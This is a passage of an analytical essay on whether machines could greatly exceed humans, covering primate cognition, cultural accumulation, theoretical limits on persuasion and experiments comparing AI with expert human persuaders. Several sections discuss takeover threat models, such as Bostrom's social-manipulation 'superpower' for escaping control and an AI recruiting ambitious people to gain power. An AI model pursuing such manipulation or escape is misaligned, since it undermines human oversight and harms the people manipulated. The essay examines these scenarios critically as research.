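People can keep track of only so many relations at once. "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed" is a grammatical sentence, but few people can understand it on first reading. It means that a mouse saw a chef, the chef attacked a senator, and the senator laughed. A machine that could keep track of twenty such relations at once might notice patterns that no unaided person would. But people usually have aids, and anyone with pencil and paper can work out what the sentence means.

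### Accumulated culture

A rival explanation attributes the gap between humans and other primates to culture. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities across generations. Each generation learns what earlier ones discovered and adds to it, so people have knowledge that none of them could have worked out alone.

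A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each generation invents 10 techniques and passes on a fixed share of all the techniques it knows. The number of techniques will level off at:

new inventions ÷ (1 − share passed on)

If each generation of a species invents ten techniques and passes on 10% of all the techniques it has, the species will end up with about 11. If it passes on 90% it will have 100, and if it passes on 99% it will have 1,000. One society could therefore have ninety times as many techniques as another even if its members were no more inventive.

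The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who worked with Herrmann on the toddler study, has suggested that this accumulation depends on the capacity, or at least the willingness, to share and understand intentions. According to de Saint-Laurent (2015) in *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?*, Tomasello's 1999 book treats this as the only significant cognitive difference between humans and other apes. De Saint-Laurent objects that he understates the social skills of other apes. Seed and Tomasello (2010) say that the skills found only in humans very likely evolved quite recently, as people developed their cultural way of life. The toddlers' large lead in copying a demonstration fits this view. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

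Archaeology gives the cultural explanation some support. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* analyses sequences of signs made by hunter-gatherers who came to Central Europe more than 40,000 years ago. It estimates that producing them took roughly as much information capacity as producing the earliest protocuneiform, a forerunner of writing that appeared in Mesopotamia more than 30,000 years later. If people already had that capacity, most of the change between making those signs and winning Nobel Prizes was in what people had learned. However, the estimate is based only on the signs, so it is indirect evidence about their makers' minds.

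Attempts to bring up apes in a human culture favour the capacity explanation. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a project in which a child and a bonobo both began learning language at three months old, through speech and a keyboard of symbols. Despite their similar experience, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19 during nine months of testing, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo could follow an instruction to put a ball on some pine needles, but he struggled when asked to give Kelly both the peas and the sweet potatoes, which required him to remember two things at once.

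Both explanations are probably partly right. Doing modern chemistry takes knowledge accumulated over generations, and also an ability to learn it that bonobos lack. Each cause may also have strengthened the other. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* describes the hypothesis that relying on culture favours genes for better learning, which lets a species rely on culture even more. Burkart and colleagues add that an animal has to practise a skill after watching another perform it, so selection for social learning also tends to improve individual learning.

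### If culture did most of the work

The more of the gap between humans and chimpanzees culture explains, the less of it is due to differences between individual brains. A chemist is far ahead of a chimpanzee largely because of what other chemists have written. The argument would then be better support for the possibility of a society of machines that greatly exceeded human society than for the possibility of one brilliant machine. Such a society could still meet Bostrom's definition, since he allows a superintelligence to consist of many lesser minds working together.

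Machines can also accumulate and share knowledge, in some ways better than people can. A student needs years to learn what a professor knows, whereas engineers can quickly make an exact copy of a trained AI system. In the simple model, the share of knowledge passed on would be close to 100%, and knowledge would keep growing as long as the machines made discoveries.

However, culture separated humans from chimpanzees so completely because chimpanzees couldn't take part in it. People can read, check and use what machines write, so some of the machines' progress would also be humanity's. To leave people as far behind as chimpanzees are now, machines would have to build up knowledge that people couldn't learn because there was too much of it or it was too complicated. Primate history has no example of such a gap between two species that both had writing.

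The cultural explanation therefore weakens the comparison with chimpanzees but does not refute it. Even if people could understand each of a machine's results, the machine might produce them so much faster than people could that it would greatly exceed people at science.

### From one gap to another

Comparing humans with chimpanzees shows that one mind can greatly exceed another, which is enough to make one that greatly exceeds ours conceivable. But even a very large gap between the two species doesn't show that a similar gap is possible above humans. Everest is far higher than a hill in Kent, and that is no reason to think a forty-kilometre mountain could exist.

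There are good reasons to think there is some room for intelligence above the human level. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* notes that people look highly intelligent compared with other animals, but suggests also using a scale that runs from zero to whatever is physically possible. *Evolution of the human brain* explains that the brain's structure limits how much it can store and how quickly it can process signals. A computer made of different materials need not have the same limits. The first aeroplane was far from the fastest possible, and it would likewise be a strange coincidence if the first species able to do chemistry were close to the best possible chemist.

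On the other hand, some of humans' advantages over chimpanzees may be ones that a species can gain only once. Writing lets people preserve any number of ideas, and there may be no second invention that matters as much. Room for a fourth item in working memory makes analogies and repeated patterns possible, but nobody knows whether room for a fortieth would add anything as useful. Deutsch holds a strong version of this view, claiming that people can already understand anything, given enough time and memory.

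Computer science gives a partial answer in the space hierarchy theorem, which Cantlon and Piantadosi cite. It proves that computers with more memory, relative to the size of the problem, can solve more problems, and that there is no level after which extra memory stops helping. But the theorem doesn't show whether people would care about the additional problems, and Bostrom's definition covers only domains of interest. Humans may already do nearly as well as anything could on the problems people care about most.

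The argument from chimpanzees can't settle how far intelligence can exceed the human level, because it rests on a single example. Studying more species won't help much, since all other animals are less intelligent than humans. Evidence about what lies above the human level has to come from particular domains. In chess, machines play much better than the human champion, but in forecasting it is still unclear how much better than the best humans a machine could be.

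### Which abilities produce power

People often also use the comparison with animals to argue that superintelligence could be dangerous. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Brock (2026) quotes a 2015 radio interview in which Bostrom said that intelligence explains human power over other animals, so machines more intelligent than humans could be very powerful relative to us. Bostrom's example was that the fate of gorillas now depends on what humans do.

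Brock objects that the gorilla comparison gives listeners "a picture of helplessness" without identifying the abilities that would let a machine put people in the same position. In Brock's view, nobody has argued for each step from doing better at a task, to being smarter in general, to being able to take control. Brock wants to know what the machine could do and how this would give it power over people who might oppose it.

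This objection is fair, and research on primates strengthens it. Scientists still disagree about whether humans got ahead mainly through greater information capacity or through culture, so they can't say which ability a machine would need. Individual cleverness may not be the most important one. A farmer can clear a forest where gorillas live without outwitting them, because the farmer has tools that other people made, a market for the crops and perhaps a government that permits the clearing. A machine could be a better chemist than anyone alive and have none of these. The comparison is also limited because gorillas had no part in designing humans and can't switch them off.

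Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* that a machine could do harm even if no one had defined intelligence, just as a forest fire burns people who know no chemistry. But Brock's question is closer to how the machine would come to do that harm.

Brock's objection leaves the concept of superintelligence intact, since Bostrom's definition doesn't mention power. But the objection does mean that anyone who uses the concept to warn of danger has to name particular abilities, such as designing weapons or persuading people, and show that machines could become much better at them than people are.

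## Why persuasion might have a ceiling

A machine with no hands, money or weapons could still talk to people who have them. This is why Bostrom lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world. A machine could use it to win supporters or escape human control. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to the relevant chapter of his book, the other five are strategy, hacking, technological research, making money and improving the system's own intelligence. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation.

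Persuasion is also a hard test for the idea that performance can go far beyond the human level. A speech persuades only if its listeners change their minds, whereas a mathematical proof is correct even if nobody likes it. Listeners may have good reasons not to change their minds, and a cleverer speaker can't simply override their judgment.

### The cat and the carrier

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski illustrates why persuasion might have a ceiling in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking can study how cats behave and think of ways to tempt this one, but he can't talk it into the carrier if it doesn't want to go. Cegłowski chose Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, because an AI system on a server would also have to get things done by talking.

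In another version, Albert Einstein is strong enough to grab the cat, but then he is using force instead of intelligence, and the cat can fight back. Cegłowski also mentions the Australian soldiers who went after emus with machine guns in the 1930s and failed because the birds scattered. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated the cat argument in June.

The example of Hawking and the cat shows that a huge advantage in intelligence doesn't guarantee success. But a cat is a poor model of a human audience, because it can't understand an offer, a warning or an argument. A machine could use all three to influence people. The emu example is even less relevant, since nobody tried to persuade the emus.

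The example also compares a persuader with its audience, whereas Bostrom's definition compares one persuader with another. A vet's assistant who puts cats into carriers every day will probably succeed more often than a physicist, even if there are some cats that neither can get in. Whether superintelligence is possible here depends on how much more often the best possible cat handler would succeed than the assistant.

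Cegłowski's talk contains some evidence for the other side. He calls himself "an incredibly persuadable person" who used to drive home from the airport listening to late-night radio and become convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. His defence is to judge the speaker as well as the argument. If strangers in robes argued that a UFO was coming and he couldn't refute them, he would still conclude that they belonged to a cult. This defence works even against someone who always wins arguments, but a persuader who understood it would avoid looking untrustworthy.

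### What could limit a persuader

Persuasion has an upper limit, since nobody can be more than fully convinced. If 90% of an audience already agrees with a claim, even a perfect persuader can add only 10 percentage points. But this limit leaves plenty of room when most of the audience disagrees. Chess has a similar limit, because nobody can win more than every game, yet machines still play far better than people.

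The audience's own beliefs and interests set tighter limits. Someone who is nearly certain of something needs very strong evidence to change their mind, and a shopkeeper won't close a profitable shop just because a stranger makes a good speech. Persuasion also depends on whether people pay attention and, when they can't check a claim, whether they trust its source. Greater intelligence would help with some of these limits more than others. A machine couldn't persuade someone who threw its leaflet away unread, but it might earn people's trust by giving them good advice for years.

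Rival persuaders also limit one another's success. If two equally skilled lawyers argue every case, each will win about half of the evenly balanced ones even if both keep improving, so an even record wouldn't show that legal skill had reached its limit. The fair test for Bostrom's definition is whether a machine would win far more often than the best human lawyer against the same opponent. Chance may decide some cases too, as it does in forecasting.

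### The prosecutor and the judge

Economists can calculate the ceiling exactly for an idealised audience. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible, guilty or not. The judge only wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report all the results.

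With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone, because innocence is more likely. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less revealing investigation. Suppose it incriminates, out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of these 60 people are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

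No prosecutor can do better than this, however able. The judge's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to the belief she started with. If she expected the evidence to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already. So if P is the share of cases in which she convicts:

0.3 = P × (her average belief when she convicts) + (1 − P) × (her average belief when she acquits)

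The judge's belief in guilt is at least 0.5 when she convicts and at least 0 when she acquits, so 0.5 × P can't be more than 0.3. P therefore can't be more than 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. The prosecutor reaches this limit by leaving the judge certain of innocence whenever she acquits and only just willing to convict whenever she convicts.

The same division works for other judges. One who convicts only when she is at least 90% sure will convict at most 0.3 ÷ 0.9 of defendants, or about 33%. The table shows the highest possible conviction rates for several kinds of judge.

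| Share of defendants who are guilty | Judge convicts at 50% | Judge convicts at 90% | Judge convicts at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 11% | 10.1% |
| 30% | 60% | 33% | 30.3% |
| 60% | 100% | 67% | 60.6% |

The first column shows the conviction rate when the investigation always reveals the truth. If 30% of defendants are guilty, a cleverly designed investigation can raise that rate by 30 percentage points when the judge requires 50% certainty to convict, but by only about 3 points when she requires 90%. Even a perfect persuader will therefore find it hard to exploit an audience that demands strong evidence before it acts.

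Ability still matters below the limit. Robertson studies a judge who is especially averse to losses, and finds that persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates this aversion. Something similar can happen in the simpler case if the judge requires 60% certainty but the prosecutor designs the investigation for 50%. The evidence never leaves her more than 50% sure of guilt, so she acquits everyone. A prosecutor who knew her real standard could win convictions in half of all cases. A machine that understood people better than any human could therefore be far more persuasive than any human without passing the limit.

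### Audiences that break the assumptions

Kamenica and Gentzkow's most important assumption is that the judge knows how the prosecutor chose the evidence and updates her beliefs correctly. Without it, the limit can disappear. Suppose a test always incriminates the guilty and wrongly incriminates 10% of the innocent. The prosecutor runs 22 such tests on each defendant, with independent errors, and shows the judge a single incriminating result if there is one. If she thinks this was the only test, she puts the probability of guilt at 81% and convicts.

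At least one of the 22 tests will incriminate an innocent person about 90% of the time, so the prosecutor wins convictions in 93% of cases. A judge who knew about the other 21 tests would put the probability of guilt at 32% and acquit. The prosecutor doesn't need great intelligence to do this, but it works only if the judge doesn't ask what evidence is missing.

The formula also assumes that the judge starts with an accurate idea of how many defendants are guilty. If she thinks 10% are guilty when 30% are, the formula gives a limit of 20% convicted. But an investigation that incriminates all the guilty and one in nine of the innocent will still persuade her to convict everyone it incriminates, which is 38% of defendants. A persuader can exceed the limit when the audience starts with a mistaken belief that the evidence will correct.

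Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't pay or threaten the judge. Kamenica (2019) separates persuasion, which works by giving people information, from changing their incentives and from making an action easier. A machine that could offer bribes would not be subject to the limit on persuasion. The model also assumes that the judge knows from the start that every defendant is either guilty or innocent, whereas a machine could suggest possibilities that its audience had never considered. Tadepalli, an economist who applies the model to worries about persuasive AI, expects that defining all the possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases.

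By contrast, the limit doesn't depend on the prosecutor reporting honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader gains at least as much in their model as in any other form of communication with the same rational audience, so being able to lie wouldn't help the prosecutor exceed the limit when listeners expect lies.

### When talk is cheap

Suppose the prosecutor has no evidence to show and can only tell the judge whether a defendant is guilty. He wants a conviction every time, so he will always say "guilty". The judge will learn nothing from this and acquit everyone. Economists call such communication "cheap talk", because the speaker can say anything without penalty.

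Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse less extreme conflicts of interest and find that talk can convey more information when the speaker and the listener want more similar things. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, works through a numerical version. It could apply to a mechanic who knows how much work a car needs and always wants to sell 0.1 more than that, where the work needed is measured from 0 to 1 and every amount is equally likely.

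Customers don't believe exact figures, because the mechanic would exaggerate if they did. The mechanic can credibly say only whether the car needs less or more than 0.3. Customers who hear "less" buy 0.15, the average for that group, and those who hear "more" buy 0.65. When a car needs exactly 0.3, the mechanic would like to sell 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. Of the two, the mechanic prefers to sell 0.15 when a car needs less than 0.3 and 0.65 when it needs more, so there is no reason to lie.

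A mechanic who wanted to sell only 0.01 too much could use as many as seven categories. One who wanted to sell 0.25 too much or more could tell customers nothing useful. Making the mechanic superintelligent wouldn't change these results, because customers know the mechanic's aims and discount what they hear accordingly. The results would change if the mechanic could hide those aims, or really did want what was best for the customer.

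A biased speaker can sometimes be useful to the listener. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who wants to make a sale but doesn't mind which one the customer buys. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and in this example, telling the customer raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. Rival speakers can help the listener too. If two advisers both know the truth, and the listener can respond to any disagreement in a way that both of them dislike, neither gains by lying while the other tells the truth.

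### Human vigilance

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks real people are also hard to fool. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he begins with the evolutionary argument that communication lasts only if both sides benefit from it on average. If listening usually harmed people, they would have evolved to stop listening.

*Why people are not as gullible as we think*, a summary of Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday*, concludes that almost all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by preachers, politicians or advertisers. Mercier believes that humans came to rely on one another's words because they became good at checking them. He calls this "open vigilance", meaning that people can be open to new information because they check who is speaking and whether the claim makes sense.

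Good arguments can still change people's minds. Mercier describes experiments with trick questions in logic and mathematics, which most people confidently get wrong. When someone gives them a good argument for the correct answer, they accept it quite easily. He thinks people are mostly reasonable with friends and colleagues but more stubborn towards the media, partly because they can't argue back. A chatbot can answer each person's objections, as a colleague would, so vigilance may protect people well against propaganda but less well against a chatbot.

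*Book Review*, on the blog Traditions of Conflict, objects that Mercier's book underestimates how well self-interested manipulation and deception can work. It accepts that people tend to resist new ideas, but not that a persuader needs long-established trust, real expertise and sound arguments to overcome that resistance. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier, points out that human instincts about food evolved before food scientists invented cheese-flavoured snacks, and that defences against persuasion could be out of date in the same way. Mercier replies that even most overweight people eat only slightly more than they need, considering how much temptation surrounds them.

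Evolution could also have left little room for persuaders to improve. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online post about AI, notes that skill at persuasion, unlike skill at mathematics, has long affected how many children people have. Humans may therefore be much closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics, where machines have advanced quickly. This is the best reason to expect a ceiling near the human level. But human persuasion evolved among people who met face to face in small groups. None of them could remember a million conversations or test a thousand versions of a sentence, so their success is weak evidence of what a persuader with those advantages could do.

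### What political campaigns achieve

Political campaigns have money, professional advice and a strong reason to persuade. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine by Kalla and Broockman. The experiments compared the choices of voters who received visits, phone calls, letters or advertisements with those of similar voters who didn't. The best estimate was that contact in the last two months before an American general election changed the vote of about one person in 800, and the most optimistic estimate was one in 175. Kalla and Broockman consider the average effect essentially zero.

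Rival campaigns cancelling each other out can't explain this, because an opposing campaign didn't know which voters were in which group and couldn't direct its replies only at those who had received a visit. Inattention is a poor explanation too, because many of the voters had talked to a canvasser at their front door. Poor technique also seems unlikely, since the same organisation had persuaded voters in a primary and a special election.

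Kalla and Broockman think that by the end of a campaign most voters have heard the arguments they care about, and that most choose by party label. Campaign contact had an average effect of about 3 percentage points in ballot measures, where voters decide on a policy without a party label to guide them. Campaigns could also change people's minds early in a general election, but the effect faded. In one experiment, television advertisements raised a candidate's support by about 5 points at first, but researchers found no effect when they measured again later.

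Advertisements had similarly small effects when researchers made sure that people watched them. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, showed 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race to 34,000 people in online experiments. On average, the advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the change in voting intentions was too small to distinguish from chance. The effects were about equally small for Democrats, Republicans and independents. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) later measured real votes after an online campaign that displayed its advertisements more than 1.1 million times, and again found a small effect.

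These studies are good evidence that an ordinary message rarely changes a vote in a contested election. They don't show what the best human persuader could achieve, since they mostly measure the average effect of brief contact with strangers. Kalla and Broockman say that campaigns might still develop more persuasive messages. Votes are also hard to change because people have often supported the same party for years. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar products has much less reason to resist persuasion.

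### Choosing the audience and the moment

A persuader who can choose whom to approach can do better than these averages. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how one organisation ran early experiments to find out which kinds of voter responded to its canvassers. In one state, choosing voters this way gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing them from polls and experience. However, such targeting worked only in some elections and took considerable resources.

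Choosing among messages also helps. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* examines 617 advertisements that campaigns tested on more than 500,000 people, and finds small but meaningful differences in how well they worked. Suppose advertisements move voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points on average, and their true effects have a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 would then typically move intentions by about 2.6 points, nearly four times the average. That falls far short of controlling voters, but it could decide a close election.

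*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI system wouldn't need to persuade most people. It could approach many ambitious individuals, drop those who resisted and help the rest gain power. If each of 500 people independently had a 1% chance of agreeing to help, the chance that at least one agreed would be over 99%. The system could also wait for a crisis. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity.

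The weak point in this argument is its assumption that each target responds independently. The post follows a debate with a friend who thinks that society reacts to new forms of manipulation and pushes back. One target who reported a suspicious approach could alert the other 499. A persuader that can choose its audience therefore does best when its targets don't talk to one another, or when nobody realises it is trying to persuade them.

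Human dictators have gained control of countries, and this has been taken as proof that a superintelligence could do the same. But dictators used soldiers, money and existing political movements as well as persuasion, so their success is weak evidence of what persuasion alone can achieve. A machine that only matched them would also not greatly exceed human performance.

### What a ceiling would prove

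A ceiling on persuasion would rule out unlimited improvement, but a system only has to greatly exceed people to count as superintelligent. If the best human prosecutor won convictions in 35% of cases and the limit was 60%, a machine could do much better. If the best human already won 58%, a machine could do only slightly better. We can't tell which case applies just from knowing that a limit exists.

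A machine could also be far better than people at persuading and still fail most of the time. If it changed the vote of one person in 40, its effect would be 20 times Kalla and Broockman's best estimate for ordinary campaigns, but the other 39 would vote as they would have anyway. Critics could reasonably call that a failure to control people, and defenders could say it greatly exceeds human performance, depending partly on whether they measure the share of the audience who change their minds or the improvement over a human persuader.

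How many people a persuader can reach also matters. Suppose a machine had reached the ceiling in single conversations, where it was no better than the best human, but could hold a million conversations at once. It would still persuade far more people in a day than any human could. As with forecasting, whether the machine counts as better than the best human depends on whether people compare single attempts or total results.

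If the ceiling turned out to be close to the human level by every reasonable measure, persuasion could be one of the exceptions that "virtually all domains" allows. This would be harder to accept if negotiation, selling, teaching and leadership had the same ceiling, because together they make up a large part of what people care about. But their limits need not be the same, since a customer may have good reason to resist a seller, while a pupil usually wants to learn what a teacher is explaining.

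A low ceiling would do more damage to Bostrom's account of how a machine might take control. *Superintelligence 8* notes that a system with strong AI research skills could use them to give itself social skills. Better social skills wouldn't help much if the limit came from the audience rather than the persuader. The machine would have to rely on its other abilities, such as hacking or making money, and it could use the money to pay people instead of persuading them.

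Anyone who argues from persuasion that superintelligence is impossible therefore has to show that people are already close to the limit, both in persuasion and in many other domains. The cat example doesn't show this, and Cegłowski doesn't claim that it does. Earlier in the same talk, he says there is probably some natural limit on intelligence, but "no a priori reason" to think that humans are anywhere near it.

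## How persuasive AI has become and where the effect levels off

Researchers can look for a ceiling on persuasion by having people and AI systems try to persuade similar audiences. In most of these experiments, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 after reading a message or chatting with a persuader. A randomly chosen control group reads nothing or chats about something neutral. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings, in percentage points. An effect of 10 could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in five moved 50. Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford led four of the largest studies.

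### Bigger models and single messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, had 24 language models write arguments of about 200 words for ten American policies, such as abolishing the electoral college. Each model wrote three messages per policy, 720 in all. The researchers recruited 25,982 American adults, who read one of these messages, a message written by a person, or nothing. The models ranged from 70 million parameters to at least 300 billion, and their persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of their size:

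effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(N ÷ 37.9)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, and ln is the natural logarithm. A model of average size, with 37.9 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.77 points. Making a model ten times bigger always adds about 2.9 points, so going from 100 billion parameters to 1,000 billion adds as much as going from 1 billion to 10 billion, but takes a hundred times as many extra parameters. The returns diminish, but a logarithmic curve has no ceiling.

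A curve that does flatten out fitted the results slightly better. It predicts that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. A third curve, which fitted a little worse, predicts a gain of perhaps 5 points. The curves are similar over the range of sizes tested but diverge beyond it, so the experiment could not establish where the effect would stop. Hackenburg and colleagues put the likely ceiling for a single message at about 12 points, but add that it could be higher for models trained to persuade.

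Size helped at least partly because small models sometimes wrote gibberish, wandered off topic or argued for the wrong side. After the researchers adjusted for this, bigger models were no longer detectably more persuasive. The biggest models already wrote coherently and stayed on topic every time, so they could not improve further in this way. No model did significantly better than the human-written messages, which had proved persuasive in earlier research. The evidence so far suggested a ceiling near the human level.

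### Conversation, training and tactics

That apparent ceiling came partly from testing short messages that readers couldn't reply to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each chat with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 for a written message from the same model.

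The researchers then compared several other ways of making AI more persuasive. The accepted journal manuscript of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* gives the starting levels, which make the gains easier to judge.

| Change | Effect before | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
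| Choosing the most promising reply (open Llama models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most promising reply (leading companies' models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o thought to have used about fifty times as much computing power in training. The gain was much smaller for the leading companies' models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' possible replies were too alike to offer much choice, though the models might also have been nearer a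 limit.

Ordinary commercial training also affected persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the estimated 3.2 points gained from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Anyone who looked only at model size would therefore have underestimated how much more persuasive models could become.

Some models and tactics seem to have been more persuasive mainly because they produced more factual claims that could be checked. Across the tactics tested, each extra claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. But more claims also meant more mistakes. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people, since a Llama model told to make things up made more of them but did not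 become more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and tactics would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who began by disagreeing. An AI using this combination would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly a third of them inaccurate.

### Frontier models and campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared AI with the advertisements that campaigns use. Their two experiments involved 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first, some participants watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college. Others discussed the same policy with a chatbot. The video raised the share of supporters by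 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. (These figures count people who support the policy, so they aren't comparable with average ratings from 0 to 100.)

The chatbots also did better than the human video at arguing against a higher minimum wage, with an effect of 13.6 points compared with 5.9. That comparison is weaker, because the video failed to play and Chen and colleagues had to estimate its effect from an earlier study. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, though even Grok did better than the video.

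These results show that a chatbot can be a better campaign tool than an advertisement. They don't show that it argues better than a person, because the chatbots, unlike an advertisement, could answer objections in a conversation that typically lasted seven turns. In the same experiments, telling models to concentrate on information didn't always make them more persuasive. It helped Claude slightly but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

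### Chatbots against expert persuaders

A fairer contest needs human persuaders who can also hold a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran such a contest in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. Human and AI persuaders argued for ten British policy positions in a text chat, and participants were not told which kind they were talking to. The leading AI models tested included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini.

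The human opponents were recruited for their skill. One group came from a tournament in which 1,154 people competed over three weeks. Another consisted of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policies and were paid for about eight hours of research. A third was 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

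| Persuader | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 9.7 | 4.2 |

During the eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and find out what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was small enough to be chance. They trailed the AI in the same study by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it.

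No individual did better than the AI either. The highest of 318 estimates of human persuaders' effects was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The researchers' method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which could hide an exceptional person. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 results were significantly better than the AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16.

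This is strong evidence against a ceiling at the level of the best humans, at least in text conversations. It is less clear whether AI *greatly* exceeds people. AI leads the coached debaters by 4.1 points, and they lead ordinary people recruited online by 5.0. If a 5-point lead makes world-class debaters far better persuaders than ordinary people, then AI is probably far better than the debaters. But if both gaps are modest, skill of any kind could make little difference to persuasion.

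### Speed and the number of claims

The AI wrote 294 words per message and answered in less than a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that speed matters in chess but is irrelevant in most other work. In this experiment, speed and length accounted for all of AI's lead over the coached debaters. There may be a limit on how persuasive anyone can be in a few short messages, since people and AI also tied when each had to write a single message of 200 words. But AI isn't limited to what a person can type. Some of the limits on people also came from the experiment, which didn't let them paste in prepared answers. A debater with a good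 library of arguments might have done better if pasting had been allowed.

The researchers think the extra words helped because they contained more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. Restricting the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how well it understood them by about 7.

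The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made between four and five afterwards. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and did no better. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims more carefully, or something else about their writing persuaded people.

Under a logarithmic relation, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of claims by the same factor. Going from 12 claims to 37, roughly three times as many, was associated with a gain of 4.2 points. If the pattern continued, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims, and the next 4.2 about 350. At the AI's usual rate of about 52 words per claim, 114 claims would fill nearly 6,000 words and take about 25 minutes to read, while 350 would take well over an hour. Few people would finish the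 longer text, and those who did might not remember the beginning. A faster machine can't do much about this, because the limit is now how much people will read.

An AI therefore seems very unlikely to grow more persuasive without limit just by saying more. It could still improve by finding the few claims that matter most to each person, although attempts at personalisation have so far added less than a point.

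Progress over time has also been modest. In the 2025 conversation study, the newer GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, averaged over all the tactics. About six months later, the AI systems in the contest with debaters reached about 13.9 points using the tactic that had worked best. Those in the spring 2026 contest with canvassers reached about 12.8. The studies covered different policies, so the comparison is rough. But persuasion has shown nothing like the rise that Chen and colleagues cite on a test of research-level mathematics, from 1% to 41% between June 2024 and December 2025.

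### Differences between audiences

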